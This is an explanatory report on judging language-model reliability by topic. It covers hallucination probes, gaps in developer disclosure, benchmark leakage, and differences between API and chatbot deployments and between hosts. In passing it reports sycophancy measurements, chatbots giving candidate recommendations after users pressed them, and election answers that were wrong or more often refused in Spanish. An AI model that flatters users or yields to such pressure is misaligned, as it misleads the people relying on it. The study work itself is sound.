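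Classifiers that predict a model's errors from its internal activity usually score close to chance when both the subject and the task differ from those in training. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained a classifier for each of six fields on five models, using the small fraction of neurons that best predicted errors, and tested every classifier on every field. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the classifier's own field and 0.563 in the others.

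Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as evidence that errors in different fields involve different neurons. However, the task also differed between fields. The model had to answer trivia questions in the general set, identify the holding of a case in law, classify the sentiment of a sentence in finance, and judge whether code was vulnerable in programming. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of changing the field from the effect of changing the task, such as from recall to classification.

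Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a similar collapse in performance and a likely reason for it. Their main dataset, RAGTruth, contains answers based on supplied text, so most errors are departures from that text rather than failures of recall. On Llama 2 7B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth but 0.51 on SQuAD, which also asks questions about supplied passages. More elaborate detectors also did little better than chance on SQuAD.

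In RAGTruth's three tasks, the model hallucinated in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that labelled every text written from structured data a hallucination and everything else correct. The rule scored 0.71, almost as high as the 0.73 of ReDeEP, a leading detector. A probe could also identify the structured-data prompts perfectly from the activations, because those prompts have a distinctive format.

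The same shortcut could make a probe look good at predicting reliability by topic. Suppose a model answers 90% of pharmacology questions and 40% of medieval history questions correctly, and a test has equal numbers of each. A probe that only recognises the subject gets an AUROC of 0.77. It can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either subject, and its score provides no information about tax law, which the test didn't cover.

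Probes generalise better when they are trained on a wider range of material. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one question set scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others. Joint training on several sets raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama 3.3 70B. Some probes failed badly on unfamiliar kinds of falsehood, with an AUROC as low as 0.28, but one trained on every domain did well on all of them. So a direction that works for many domains can exist even when training on a single domain doesn't find it, although the researchers used labelled examples from every domain to find this one.

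Cho and colleagues supplied the answers themselves and recorded the activations after the model had processed them, which is common in this research. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) shows why scores obtained this way may not apply in practice. Its probe scored 0.943 on pairs of prepared right and wrong answers, but the same direction scored 0.477 on text the model had generated itself.

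### Answers that a model ranks first but doesn't give

Some errors occur even though the activations contain enough information to pick out the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure this by looking at how a model ranks possible answers. For one question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

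K depends on how the answers are scored. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, either for the answer itself or for the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. Internal methods can also use the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

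In one example, researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Two of the candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and its output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three pairs. Scores from asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly, and a probe on its activations ranked all eight correctly.

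The full study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best external method in relative terms (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Part of it may exist because the probe was trained on labelled questions of the same four types and the external methods were not.

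Gekhman and colleagues also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in those samples. The probe can't select an answer the model hasn't generated, and using it to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

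Retrieval can also fail for facts that a model normally recalls. Simhi and colleagues took questions that models had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again with different prompts. Between 3% and 14% of the answers were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

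Even a perfect measure of the facts stored in a model would therefore overstate how reliably the model answers questions about them. The difference between Gemma and Llama suggests that the size of this error would vary between models, and it may also vary between topics.

### Extracting facts by asking for them

Another approach is to question the model systematically, without looking at its activations, and compile its answers into a list of what it will say. In *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Geva and colleagues did this with GPT-3, starting from 140 people, places, works and other subjects. For Alan Turing, they asked the model which kinds of fact apply, such as place of birth and education, and then asked for each one. They could then do the same for any new subjects that appeared in the answers.

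To limit errors, the program used prompts that included examples in which the right response was "Don't know", and it kept an answer only if the model gave it for at least two phrasings of the question. Between 82% and 92% of the resulting facts were correct.

That figure is the accuracy of the facts on the list. Cohen and colleagues could not calculate what share of the model's knowledge they had found, because nobody has a complete list of what the model knows. Extraction may miss the obscure facts that a specialist would ask about. It produces questions and answers automatically, but the answers still have to be checked, which Cohen and colleagues did using web searches and other outside sources.

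*Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) automates the search for weak areas. A program trained by reinforcement learning uses one model to write questions for smaller ones, and learns which questions they answer with high confidence and which with high uncertainty. The method assumes that the model writing the questions has more knowledge than the models being tested, so it is hard to apply to the most capable model available. Because it measures confidence, it can also miss questions that a model answers wrongly with high confidence.

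### The labelled answers that a probe needs

Probes can't replace testing on a new topic, because training one for that topic requires test results. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that about 160 labelled trivia questions were enough to train a robust probe, and that 2,560 worked as well as their full set of more than 48,000. But 160 marked answers on a topic give a direct estimate of the model's accuracy without a probe. If 70% are correct, its accuracy on similar questions is probably within about seven points of 70%.

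Reusing a probe trained on another topic avoids labelling only if the probe works on the new topic, and checking this requires answers from that topic labelled right or wrong. Even a high AUROC on the new topic would not show how accurate the model is, because AUROC measures only whether right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A probe could score every right answer above every wrong one whether the model got 20% or 90% of the questions right. Converting the probe's scores into an accuracy figure also requires labelled answers from the new topic.

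A probe can save work after this initial testing. Suppose a hospital has marked a few hundred of a model's answers about drug doses and has 50,000 more questions from its staff, with no answer key. It could run the model once on each question and sort the questions by the probe's score. If those about children's doses cluster near the bottom, the pharmacists know to focus on them. They would still have to check some of the answers, since the low scores might come from how people phrase such questions.

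The hospital could also use the probe while the model is in service, to send low-scoring questions to a search tool or a pharmacist before the model answers. Running a simple probe takes almost no compute compared with generating an answer. Adapting one to a new subject can take little labelled data, although very small training sets limit its quality. With 25 labelled examples on GPT-2, Cho and colleagues reached an AUROC of only 0.69, which was 90% of their score with the full data.

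All of this requires access to the activations, which anyone with enough hardware to run a downloaded model can record. Customers who use a closed model over the internet normally receive only its text, so they depend on the developer to run such a probe and publish the results.

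## What technical reports leave out

Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, and they publish some of what they know in technical reports. These reports can run to dozens of pages, mostly about the model's design and its average scores. Outside tests have reproduced most of the scores that researchers have checked. The reports contain little about which subjects the training text covered or how often the model is wrong in each.

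### What the DeepSeek-V4 report contains

In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two open-weight models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, with a report of more than 50 pages, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that is very detailed about engineering. This table compares what the report contains about V4-Pro with what someone interested in a particular topic would still need to know.

| | In the report | Missing |
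|---|---|---|
| Design | 61 layers, 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token | Little that matters for topics |
| Training settings | 33 trillion tokens, the learning rate, batch sizes of up to 94.4 million tokens | Little that matters for topics |
| Pretraining data | Broad kinds of text, such as code and web pages | Named sources, the share of each kind, the amount of text on each subject |
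| Post-training | The method, with examples of the fields it covered | A full list of the fields |
| Knowledge tests | One score for each benchmark | Scores by subject, and wrong answers counted separately from abstentions |
| Problems | Unstable training runs, some weak task types | Subjects the model handles badly |

The section on building V4's pretraining data is two paragraphs long. DeepSeek lists mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". It says it prioritized scientific papers and technical reports, and that a larger multilingual collection helped the models learn "long-tail knowledge across different cultures". A reader might reasonably expect V4 to know more science than its predecessor, but can't tell which sciences or cultures it knows more about.

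In post-training, DeepSeek made specialist models and then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. Its technical report lists mathematics, coding, following instructions, and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, as examples of the specialist fields. Readers cannot tell from the report whether DeepSeek made a specialist in law or medicine.

DeepSeek published a single score for V4-Pro's base model on SuperGPQA, a knowledge test that covers 285 graduate disciplines. The model scored 53.9% overall, but a pharmacologist can't tell whether it scored above or below that in pharmacology.

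On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, the finished V4-Pro answered 57.9% correctly at its highest reasoning setting. The other 42.1% could be wrong answers, abstentions or a mixture. The net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, would be 15.8 if they were all wrong answers and 57.9 if they were all abstentions.

DeepSeek does publish some unflattering results. V4-Pro's base model scored lower than the older V3.2 on the coding test BigCodeBench and on a Chinese mathematics test. DeepSeek also admits it doesn't fully understand why its two remedies for unstable training work. But the report's conclusion discusses only the complicated architecture and these remedies as limitations, not factual errors.

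### What peer review added to the DeepSeek-R1 paper

*Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on an earlier reasoning model, R1, in September 2025. Very few major language models had gone through peer review at a journal before. After the reviewers commented, DeepSeek added more information about safety and more technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. It also told the reviewers that it had not trained R1 by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

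The reviewers could judge whether such statements were plausible and ask for a fuller explanation, but they could not check them against the training text, which DeepSeek has not released. The paper was also about using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, so reviewing its claims did not mean assessing how accurately R1 answers questions about law or medicine.

### How far to trust published scores

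A published score means little if nobody knows how the developer obtained it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines test results from leaderboards, software logs and community contributions into a database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For ordinary benchmarks, it checks whether each record includes two basic settings, the temperature and the maximum answer length. In June 2026, 202 of the 213 results for GPT-5 lacked at least one of them.

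Both settings can change a score, as the length limit did for the small Qwen model on the mathematics test MATH-500. GPT-5's scores on that test ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three sources, and Reuel and colleagues think differences in set-up probably caused the gap. Across the database, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

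Developers' records were less complete than outsiders' records. The database had results from both groups for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For those pairs, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

These figures may exaggerate how little developers disclose. DeepSeek's V4 report states that its knowledge and reasoning tests were run at a temperature of 1.0, a detail that a database collecting scores from many places could easily miss. The software that matched benchmark names was right in only 77.4% of a sample, and confusing two tests can make their scores seem to conflict. One of the most striking conflicts, between scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on the same benchmark, may come from confusing two models, because the Llama 3.2 family includes models of very different sizes.

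Repeating the tests is a more direct check. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at AWS AI Labs did this in *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, using four benchmarks of programming and command-line work. They built a harness, the software through which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code, and ran each model five times on each benchmark they tested that model on.

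Gupta and colleagues compared their results with published scores for 66 pairs of a model and a benchmark. In 44 cases, the published score fell within the 95% confidence interval of the new result. In another 17, the model did better than its developer had reported. Only five published scores were higher than the researchers could reproduce, and four of those came from one benchmark with a known flaw.

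This is good evidence that developers rarely inflate their coding scores by much, though it could miss small exaggerations. On Terminal-Bench-2, the benchmark with the fewest runs, the interval for a model that solves 60% of the tasks would extend about 4.5 points in each direction. The study included no DeepSeek models and did not test factual recall.

Reproducing the scores also took some adjusting of the prompts. Claude models did better when the prompt suggested a number of tool calls, such as 50 or more, but the same prompt made Gemini and Grok models issue empty calls until they reached that number. Gemini and Grok models did better with a general instruction to use tools as much as possible.

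The two studies are compatible. A skilled team with plenty of computing power can usually match a developer's coding scores, even though the public record seldom includes the settings others would need. But a report can be accurate about every test it lists and contain nothing about the topic a user has in mind.

### From a benchmark score to a topic

The choice of benchmark can hide a large difference in knowledge. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the two models have almost the same score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, when both answer without extended reasoning:

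| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 82.9% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 23.1% | 45.0% |

V4-Pro answers short factual questions correctly almost twice as often as the cheaper model, which DeepSeek attributes to V4-Pro's larger number of parameters. A buyer who saw only the first row would conclude that the cheaper model knows just as much. DeepSeek published both rows, but a developer could publish only the first without reporting anything false. Users also have to decide which test is more like their own questions, and a question about Swiss inheritance law may not be much like either.

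Test questions can also leak into the training text, often with their answers. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about tax, and the model has memorised the answers to 30 of them from the web. If it can answer half of the others, it scores 65%, but it would get only 50% on new questions. Leaks may affect some topics more than others. If many websites copy questions from a popular law exam and few copy those from a pharmacy exam, the model will look better at law than it is.

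Outsiders usually can't check whether a model's training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate it. Islam and Zaman audited 41 model releases and found that none fully documented this overlap, although some developers reported it for selected benchmarks. Earlier researchers had found benchmark questions in C4, a public collection of web text, so overlap is a real possibility.

Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of a different kind of leak, in the test files rather than the training text. In SWE-Bench-Pro, a model receives a copy of a software project and must make a change, such as fixing a fault. The public copies also contained the project's later history, where a model could find information about the real solution. This raised the affected models' scores by up to 6.9%. As with leaks in training text, readers cannot assume that a higher score means greater ability.

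Averaging scores causes a different problem, because the model that does better in one subject or language may do worse in another. With both models at their highest reasoning settings, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and V4-Flash scored 34.1%. On Chinese-SimpleQA, a similar test in Chinese, V4-Flash scored higher, with 78.9% to Opus's 76.4%. Opus's average across the two tests is about five points higher, which would mislead someone who mainly asks factual questions in Chinese.

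DeepSeek's own test of office work has so few tasks that even a full breakdown by industry would show little about any one field. It compared V4-Pro with Opus 4.6 on 30 tasks from 13 industries, including finance, education and law, which averages between two and three tasks per industry. Human judges rated V4-Pro at least as good in 63% of cases. If the two models were equally good at legal work and there were no ties, V4-Pro would win both of two legal tasks by luck a quarter of the time.

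A model with a very high average success rate can still fail often for the people who need it most. In its report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company claims that the model can complete more than 95% of real-world tasks, but acknowledges that it trails much larger models on scientific agent tasks that require expert knowledge. If those tasks make up much of the remainder, a research chemist could see far more failures than the average suggests.

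### How much developers disclose about training data

A breakdown of the training text by subject would help users judge where a model is likely to be weak, though it would not replace testing. Islam and Zaman looked for this kind of information in reports published through August 2026, using 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose. On average, open-weight releases met 5.2 of the criteria and fully open releases met 16.1.

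Some of the criteria bear directly on topics. The table gives the number of releases that met each one.

| | Open-weight releases (27) | Fully open releases (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Share of each subject area | 0 | 3 |
| Share of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Enough information to reproduce the data | 0 | 14 |
| Training code | 0 | 14 |
| Overlap with test questions | 0 | 0 |

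Developers readily publish the total amount of training text, but that figure is of little use for judging how reliably a model will handle a topic. None of the 27 open-weight releases met the criterion for disclosing subject areas. The criterion is strict, however, so a release may have failed it even though the developer published some of the required information.

Disclosure has not steadily improved. When Islam and Zaman compared successive releases from the same family, scores fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek met six criteria with its first three releases but only three with V4-Flash. Meta named the data sources for the first Llama model and gave the proportion from each, but its reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 contain no equivalent list. The 2025 edition of the Transparency Index also found renewed declines.

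Some companies publish a breakdown of their training data. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built mainly for Korean and trained on 19.7 trillion tokens. Of these, 13 trillion are general English text, 3.7 trillion are mathematics and code, and 0.4 trillion (about 2%) are specialised text on finance, medicine and law. The report does not give separate figures for these three fields. Their true shares are probably higher, because the general English text presumably contains medical and legal pages too.

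The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists the training mixture for each stage of pretraining by language and by kind of content, but the categories are too broad for most users. Legal documents and patents come under "Academic Papers", while encyclopaedias and news fall into a final row for minor categories. The percentages also describe the planned mixture, which may differ slightly from what the model processed, because the developers used only 6.4 trillion of about 8 trillion planned tokens in the first stage.

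Even the phrase "open data" can mean several things. Blankvoort's *How to assess openness of training data*, a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, distinguishes four things a developer might publish: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method, or the full dataset. Any one of them counts as satisfactory in the index, which rates how open models are. A model can therefore get credit for disclosing its data when its developer has explained only how it filtered the text, which may reveal nothing about the subjects covered.

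Companies probably keep training data private partly for commercial reasons. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, explain that companies limit access to closed models because of concerns about intellectual property, competition and revenue. The same concerns would apply to the training data of an open-weight model. Once a company has published the weights, the data may be one of the few advantages it still has over rivals.

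Copyright is another likely reason. Blankvoort notes that a list of sources is useful mainly for assessing rights, and that many datasets with open licences still contain copyrighted material. Publishing such a list makes it easier for copyright owners to find their work in it.

These reasons are stronger for some kinds of disclosure than for others. A table showing how much training text covers each of several hundred subjects would reveal something to competitors, but it would not identify any particular book or website. Concerns about training data also don't explain why a developer would withhold test results by subject. When a benchmark labels each question with its subject, the developer can calculate those scores from the answers the model has already given.

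### What fully open releases make possible

With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, outsiders can investigate much of what a technical report leaves out. They can search the training text for a benchmark's questions and exclude any they find from the score. They can also see what the filters removed, estimate how much text covers a subject, and compare saved copies of the model from different points in training to find out when it learned a fact.

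Until recently, fully open models were often weaker than other models, but that is changing. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six fully open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Its developers compared the largest with four open-weight models from around the same time, and it came first or second on most of the agent and coding benchmarks. These results are little help in judging factual recall, but they weaken the argument that developers must keep their data secret to build a competitive model.

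A release can include its training data without fully describing it. Olmo 3 met 17 of Islam and Zaman's 24 criteria and is one of the few releases with an adequate breakdown by subject area. But none of the 14 fully open releases met the criterion for languages. To find out how much Swahili text about tax a model was trained on, a reader would have to identify the language and subject of each document.

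The results of such a search would apply only to models trained on the same data. A count of the pharmacology articles in Olmo 3's training text does not help predict Kimi K3's recall of pharmacology, because Kimi K3's developer chose and filtered its training text separately. Even for Olmo 3, the count would only roughly predict what the model recalls.

A forecast from the data would therefore still need checking against the model's answers, which is the one step that doesn't require the model to be open. Miller and colleagues reviewed several hundred research papers and found eight main ways in which researchers use language models. Seven mostly or always need the weights. The eighth, prompting, means giving a model inputs and studying its outputs, and it works on closed models too. A hospital that wants to know how often a model is wrong about drug doses can put its own questions to an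 open or closed model and mark the answers.

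## Why the same weights behave differently once deployed

A hospital that tests a model on the hospital's own questions learns how well one particular set-up did at the time. Staff may later use the same model through another app or hosting company, or after an unannounced update, and any of these can change the answers. Scores on broad benchmarks usually change by a few percentage points, but researchers have measured gaps of 19 points or more on some individual tests.

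### From the question to the answer

When a nurse asks a chatbot about a child's dose of a medicine, the model receives more than the question. The software first adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the product, such as to keep answers short or to recommend seeing a doctor. It then adds the earlier messages in the conversation and, in some products, notes about the user from previous conversations. It separates the messages with a chat template, which is a fixed pattern of markers.

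Earlier messages can affect whether a model answers. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York's state elections. All five declined at first, so a test that stopped after one message would have recorded only refusals. After two or three prompts, including one in which the user claimed to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Google's Gemini listed candidates who matched the user's politics.

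If the product has a search tool, the software also adds passages from web pages, so the answer depends partly on what is online that day. In HalluHard, search greatly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's errors in medicine but slightly increased them in programming.

The serving software then runs the weights on the host's hardware, often rounding numbers to save memory, and picks the tokens. Besides temperature, it usually has a setting called top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p and discards the rest. If the probabilities are 70% for Canberra, 20% for Sydney and 10% for Melbourne, a top-p of 0.9 removes Melbourne and raises Canberra to 78%, while a top-p of 0.7 leaves only Canberra.

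A system can give contradictory answers to the same question even when nothing in it has changed, because the software picks tokens partly at random. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether each of more than 700 claims was true, using identical wording ten times per claim. About 80% of the answers were correct, but for several claims ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

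Finally, a filter may block the answer or pass the question to another model, as Anthropic's safeguards did with some requests to Claude Fable 5. The company can change any of these parts without renaming the product.

### API scores and chatbot scores

Testers usually send benchmark questions through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to a model and receive its answer. Most people use a chatbot. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) asked seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions both ways.

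They used nine benchmarks. Six were well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, from which they took 858 questions. The others were AA-Omniscience and a test of social bias, with 200 questions each, and a test of sycophancy with 100 pairs of posts. They asked everything five times between March and May 2026.

Wang and colleagues tried to remove every difference they could control between the API and the chatbot. They switched off memory and tools, opened a new chat for each question, and submitted the question to both within seconds so that an update was unlikely to affect only one of them. They could not switch off Gemini's web search, so they told Gemini not to search.

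On average, the chatbots scored 3.4 points lower than the APIs. The table gives the average gap for each system and its accuracy on the AA-Omniscience questions.

| System | Average gap, nine benchmarks (points) | AA-Omniscience, API | AA-Omniscience, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 63.1% | 53.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 14.1% | 11.6% |
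| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 44.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 55.6% | 49.9% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 50.4% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 63.2% | 61.5% |

The largest gap between the API and the chatbot was in sycophancy. The test presents a personal dispute twice, the second time with the moral roles reversed, and counts how often the model sides with the writer in both versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 27% of the pairs through the API and 56% in the chatbot. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a word in an ambiguous sentence refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the chatbot. The chatbot occasionally did better. GPT 5.3 Instant scored about 2.5 points higher there on the social bias test.

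API scores were still a good guide to which system recalled the most facts. On AA-Omniscience, the API and chatbot rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation was only 0.11 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, but all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96% on it, close enough for small differences to change their order.

The AA-Omniscience figures in the table count only correct answers, so they don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. In the chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash Fast's net score would fall by 9.8 points if it abstained on the questions it no longer got right, and by 19.6 points if it answered them wrongly.

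Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API by adding system prompts that people had published for five of the systems, though these may have been incomplete or out of date. The prompts made repeated answers less consistent, as in the chatbots, but only reduced the average gap in accuracy from 6.5 points to 6.4. (This average is larger than 3.4 because it ignores which route scored higher.) In a smaller experiment on two benchmarks, changing the temperature and top-p did not significantly affect accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight comparisons.

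This leaves several possible causes, including hidden filters, differences in serving software and different weights. Companies do not reveal which version of a model answers each chatbot message, so Wang and colleagues matched each chatbot to the API model with the closest name. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing two different models. The published score overstates the accuracy users get from the product either way, but the study cannot prove that identical weights behave differently.

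### Different hosts for the same open weights

Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison because many companies serve the same published file. Soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Artificial Analysis compared the model's performance across hosting companies. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reported that results varied most on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems.

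ndurner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that Amazon's Bedrock service scored 6.3 points below the leading host on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI were both 10% behind the leader on AIME, and Bedrock was 4.9% behind on a test of following instructions. A different host led each test.

Artificial Analysis runs GPQA Diamond 16 times and AIME 32 times for each host, so differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Scores later rose although the published weights had not changed, presumably because hosts corrected their set-ups. A customer who tested the model at one host in August could have got noticeably different results from another host, or from the same host a few months later.

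Moonshot AI found similar problems with its Kimi models. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes Kimi K2's performance as inconsistent across hosts and offers a tool for comparing them. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the later K2.6 model, attributes many odd user-reported benchmark scores to wrong temperature and top-p settings. In response, the company fixed temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for thinking mode in its own API. It then found large differences between its API and other companies' services on another benchmark, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread.

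Moonshot AI competes with these hosts to sell access to Kimi, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to their faults. But an engineer working with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, ran into the same kind of problem. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Kimi K2's performance on Moonshot AI's own API, where it formatted tool requests correctly almost every time. The model at first behaved very differently on vLLM. The recommended fix includes downloading a copy of Kimi K2 with a newer chat template, which changes the markers around the messages but not the weights.

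Moonshot AI now offers hosts six checks, which cover the API's settings, reading text in images, answering questions about images, long mathematics problems, tool requests and programming. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. These checks should catch serious errors in running the model, but none of them measures recall of facts in law or medicine, such as drug doses.

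### Rounded numbers and serving faults

Hosts often quantize weights, meaning they store them with fewer digits than the developer used in training. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight but only half a terabyte at 4 bits, so the host needs fewer chips to run it. Each rounded weight is slightly wrong, and the errors slightly change the probability of every token.

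Such a change hardly matters for a well-known fact. If Canberra has a probability of 70% and Sydney 20%, shifting two points from Canberra to Sydney leaves Canberra far ahead. But suppose the right answer to an obscure question has 31% and a wrong one has 30%. The same shift puts the wrong answer first, and software that always takes the most probable token will now print it every time. Rounding should therefore damage weakly stored facts first, while scores on common facts stay almost the same. This is a prediction from how models work, so a hospital with a rounded model would need to check it by putting obscure questions to both the original and rounded versions.

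A test of common facts would detect such damage poorly. Moonshot AI checks for it with the long mathematics problems, because they reveal errors that short benchmarks miss. A question about a rare drug interaction needs only a short answer, so a model could pass the mathematics test and still have lost that fact.

Precision can also cause outright faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one that affected some Claude models. They calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but a compiler, the program that prepares code for the chips, converted some of the later steps to 32 bits. The two sets of calculations could then give different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped that token altogether. In the Canberra example, it would have to choose between Sydney and Melbourne, which are both wrong.

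In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code and removed a workaround that had been in place since December 2024. This exposed a second fault in the step that finds the most probable tokens. The fault appeared only with certain models, and only when the chips processed certain numbers of requests together. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

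Two more faults overlapped with this one. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so a few users saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers. The other fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at the beginning of August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Some users were affected much more than others, because a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up questions sent there too.

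Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the scores were noisy. An average would also have hidden it, since a fault that affects 0.8% of requests lowers accuracy by less than one point even if it makes all of those answers wrong. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, and it promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use. It did not break the faults down by subject, so its account does not show that they affected some topics more than others.

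### Voting questions in the United States

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products on questions that voters ask. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the researchers took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had collected about 152,000 answers on 63 close races.

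In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The rate of inaccurate or outdated answers varied widely by product, from one in ten for ChatGPT to one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude. In an example that NPR saw, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

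AA-Omniscience scores would not have predicted this, since Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were one point apart on its leaderboard, though the products in the voting test may have run other versions. Election deadlines change with every election and differ between states, so a chatbot has to look up the current rule, and its success depends at least as much on its search tool as on its weights.

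Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through the API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface and found them similar.

The objection is reasonable in principle, since a safeguard that sends voters to an official website would improve Claude's answers only where it is switched on. The reply is some evidence against it, although the comparison was internal. Wang and colleagues also found that all three Claude models they tested scored higher on average through the API, so testing through the API does not generally put Claude at a disadvantage. But none of their benchmarks was about elections, so their comparison would miss the effect of a safeguard specific to that subject.

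The language of the question mattered too. The researchers asked some questions in both English and Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time in Spanish, compared with 14% in English.

Another 2026 study of how well AI products answer voters' questions, States United's *AI and Elections*, had more encouraging results. CyberScoop reports that in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, the error rates of both products it covered had dropped to zero. One of them, ChatGPT, still gave incomplete lists of the candidates in current primaries for governor 88.9% of the time. Gardner's figure of one in ten for ChatGPT comes from different questions and places, so both results can be right. The error rate also depends heavily on whether the marker counts a missing candidate as an error.

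The products changed during the study. Over the whole period, social media accounted for 6% of the sources that the seven products cited, and campaign websites for 4.6%. In October the products cited social media much less, and they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as all social platforms combined. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the figure of one in four may already have been out of date when readers saw it.

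### The same questions every day for ten weeks

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact measured changes over time for its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. It asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's Turkish news article *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

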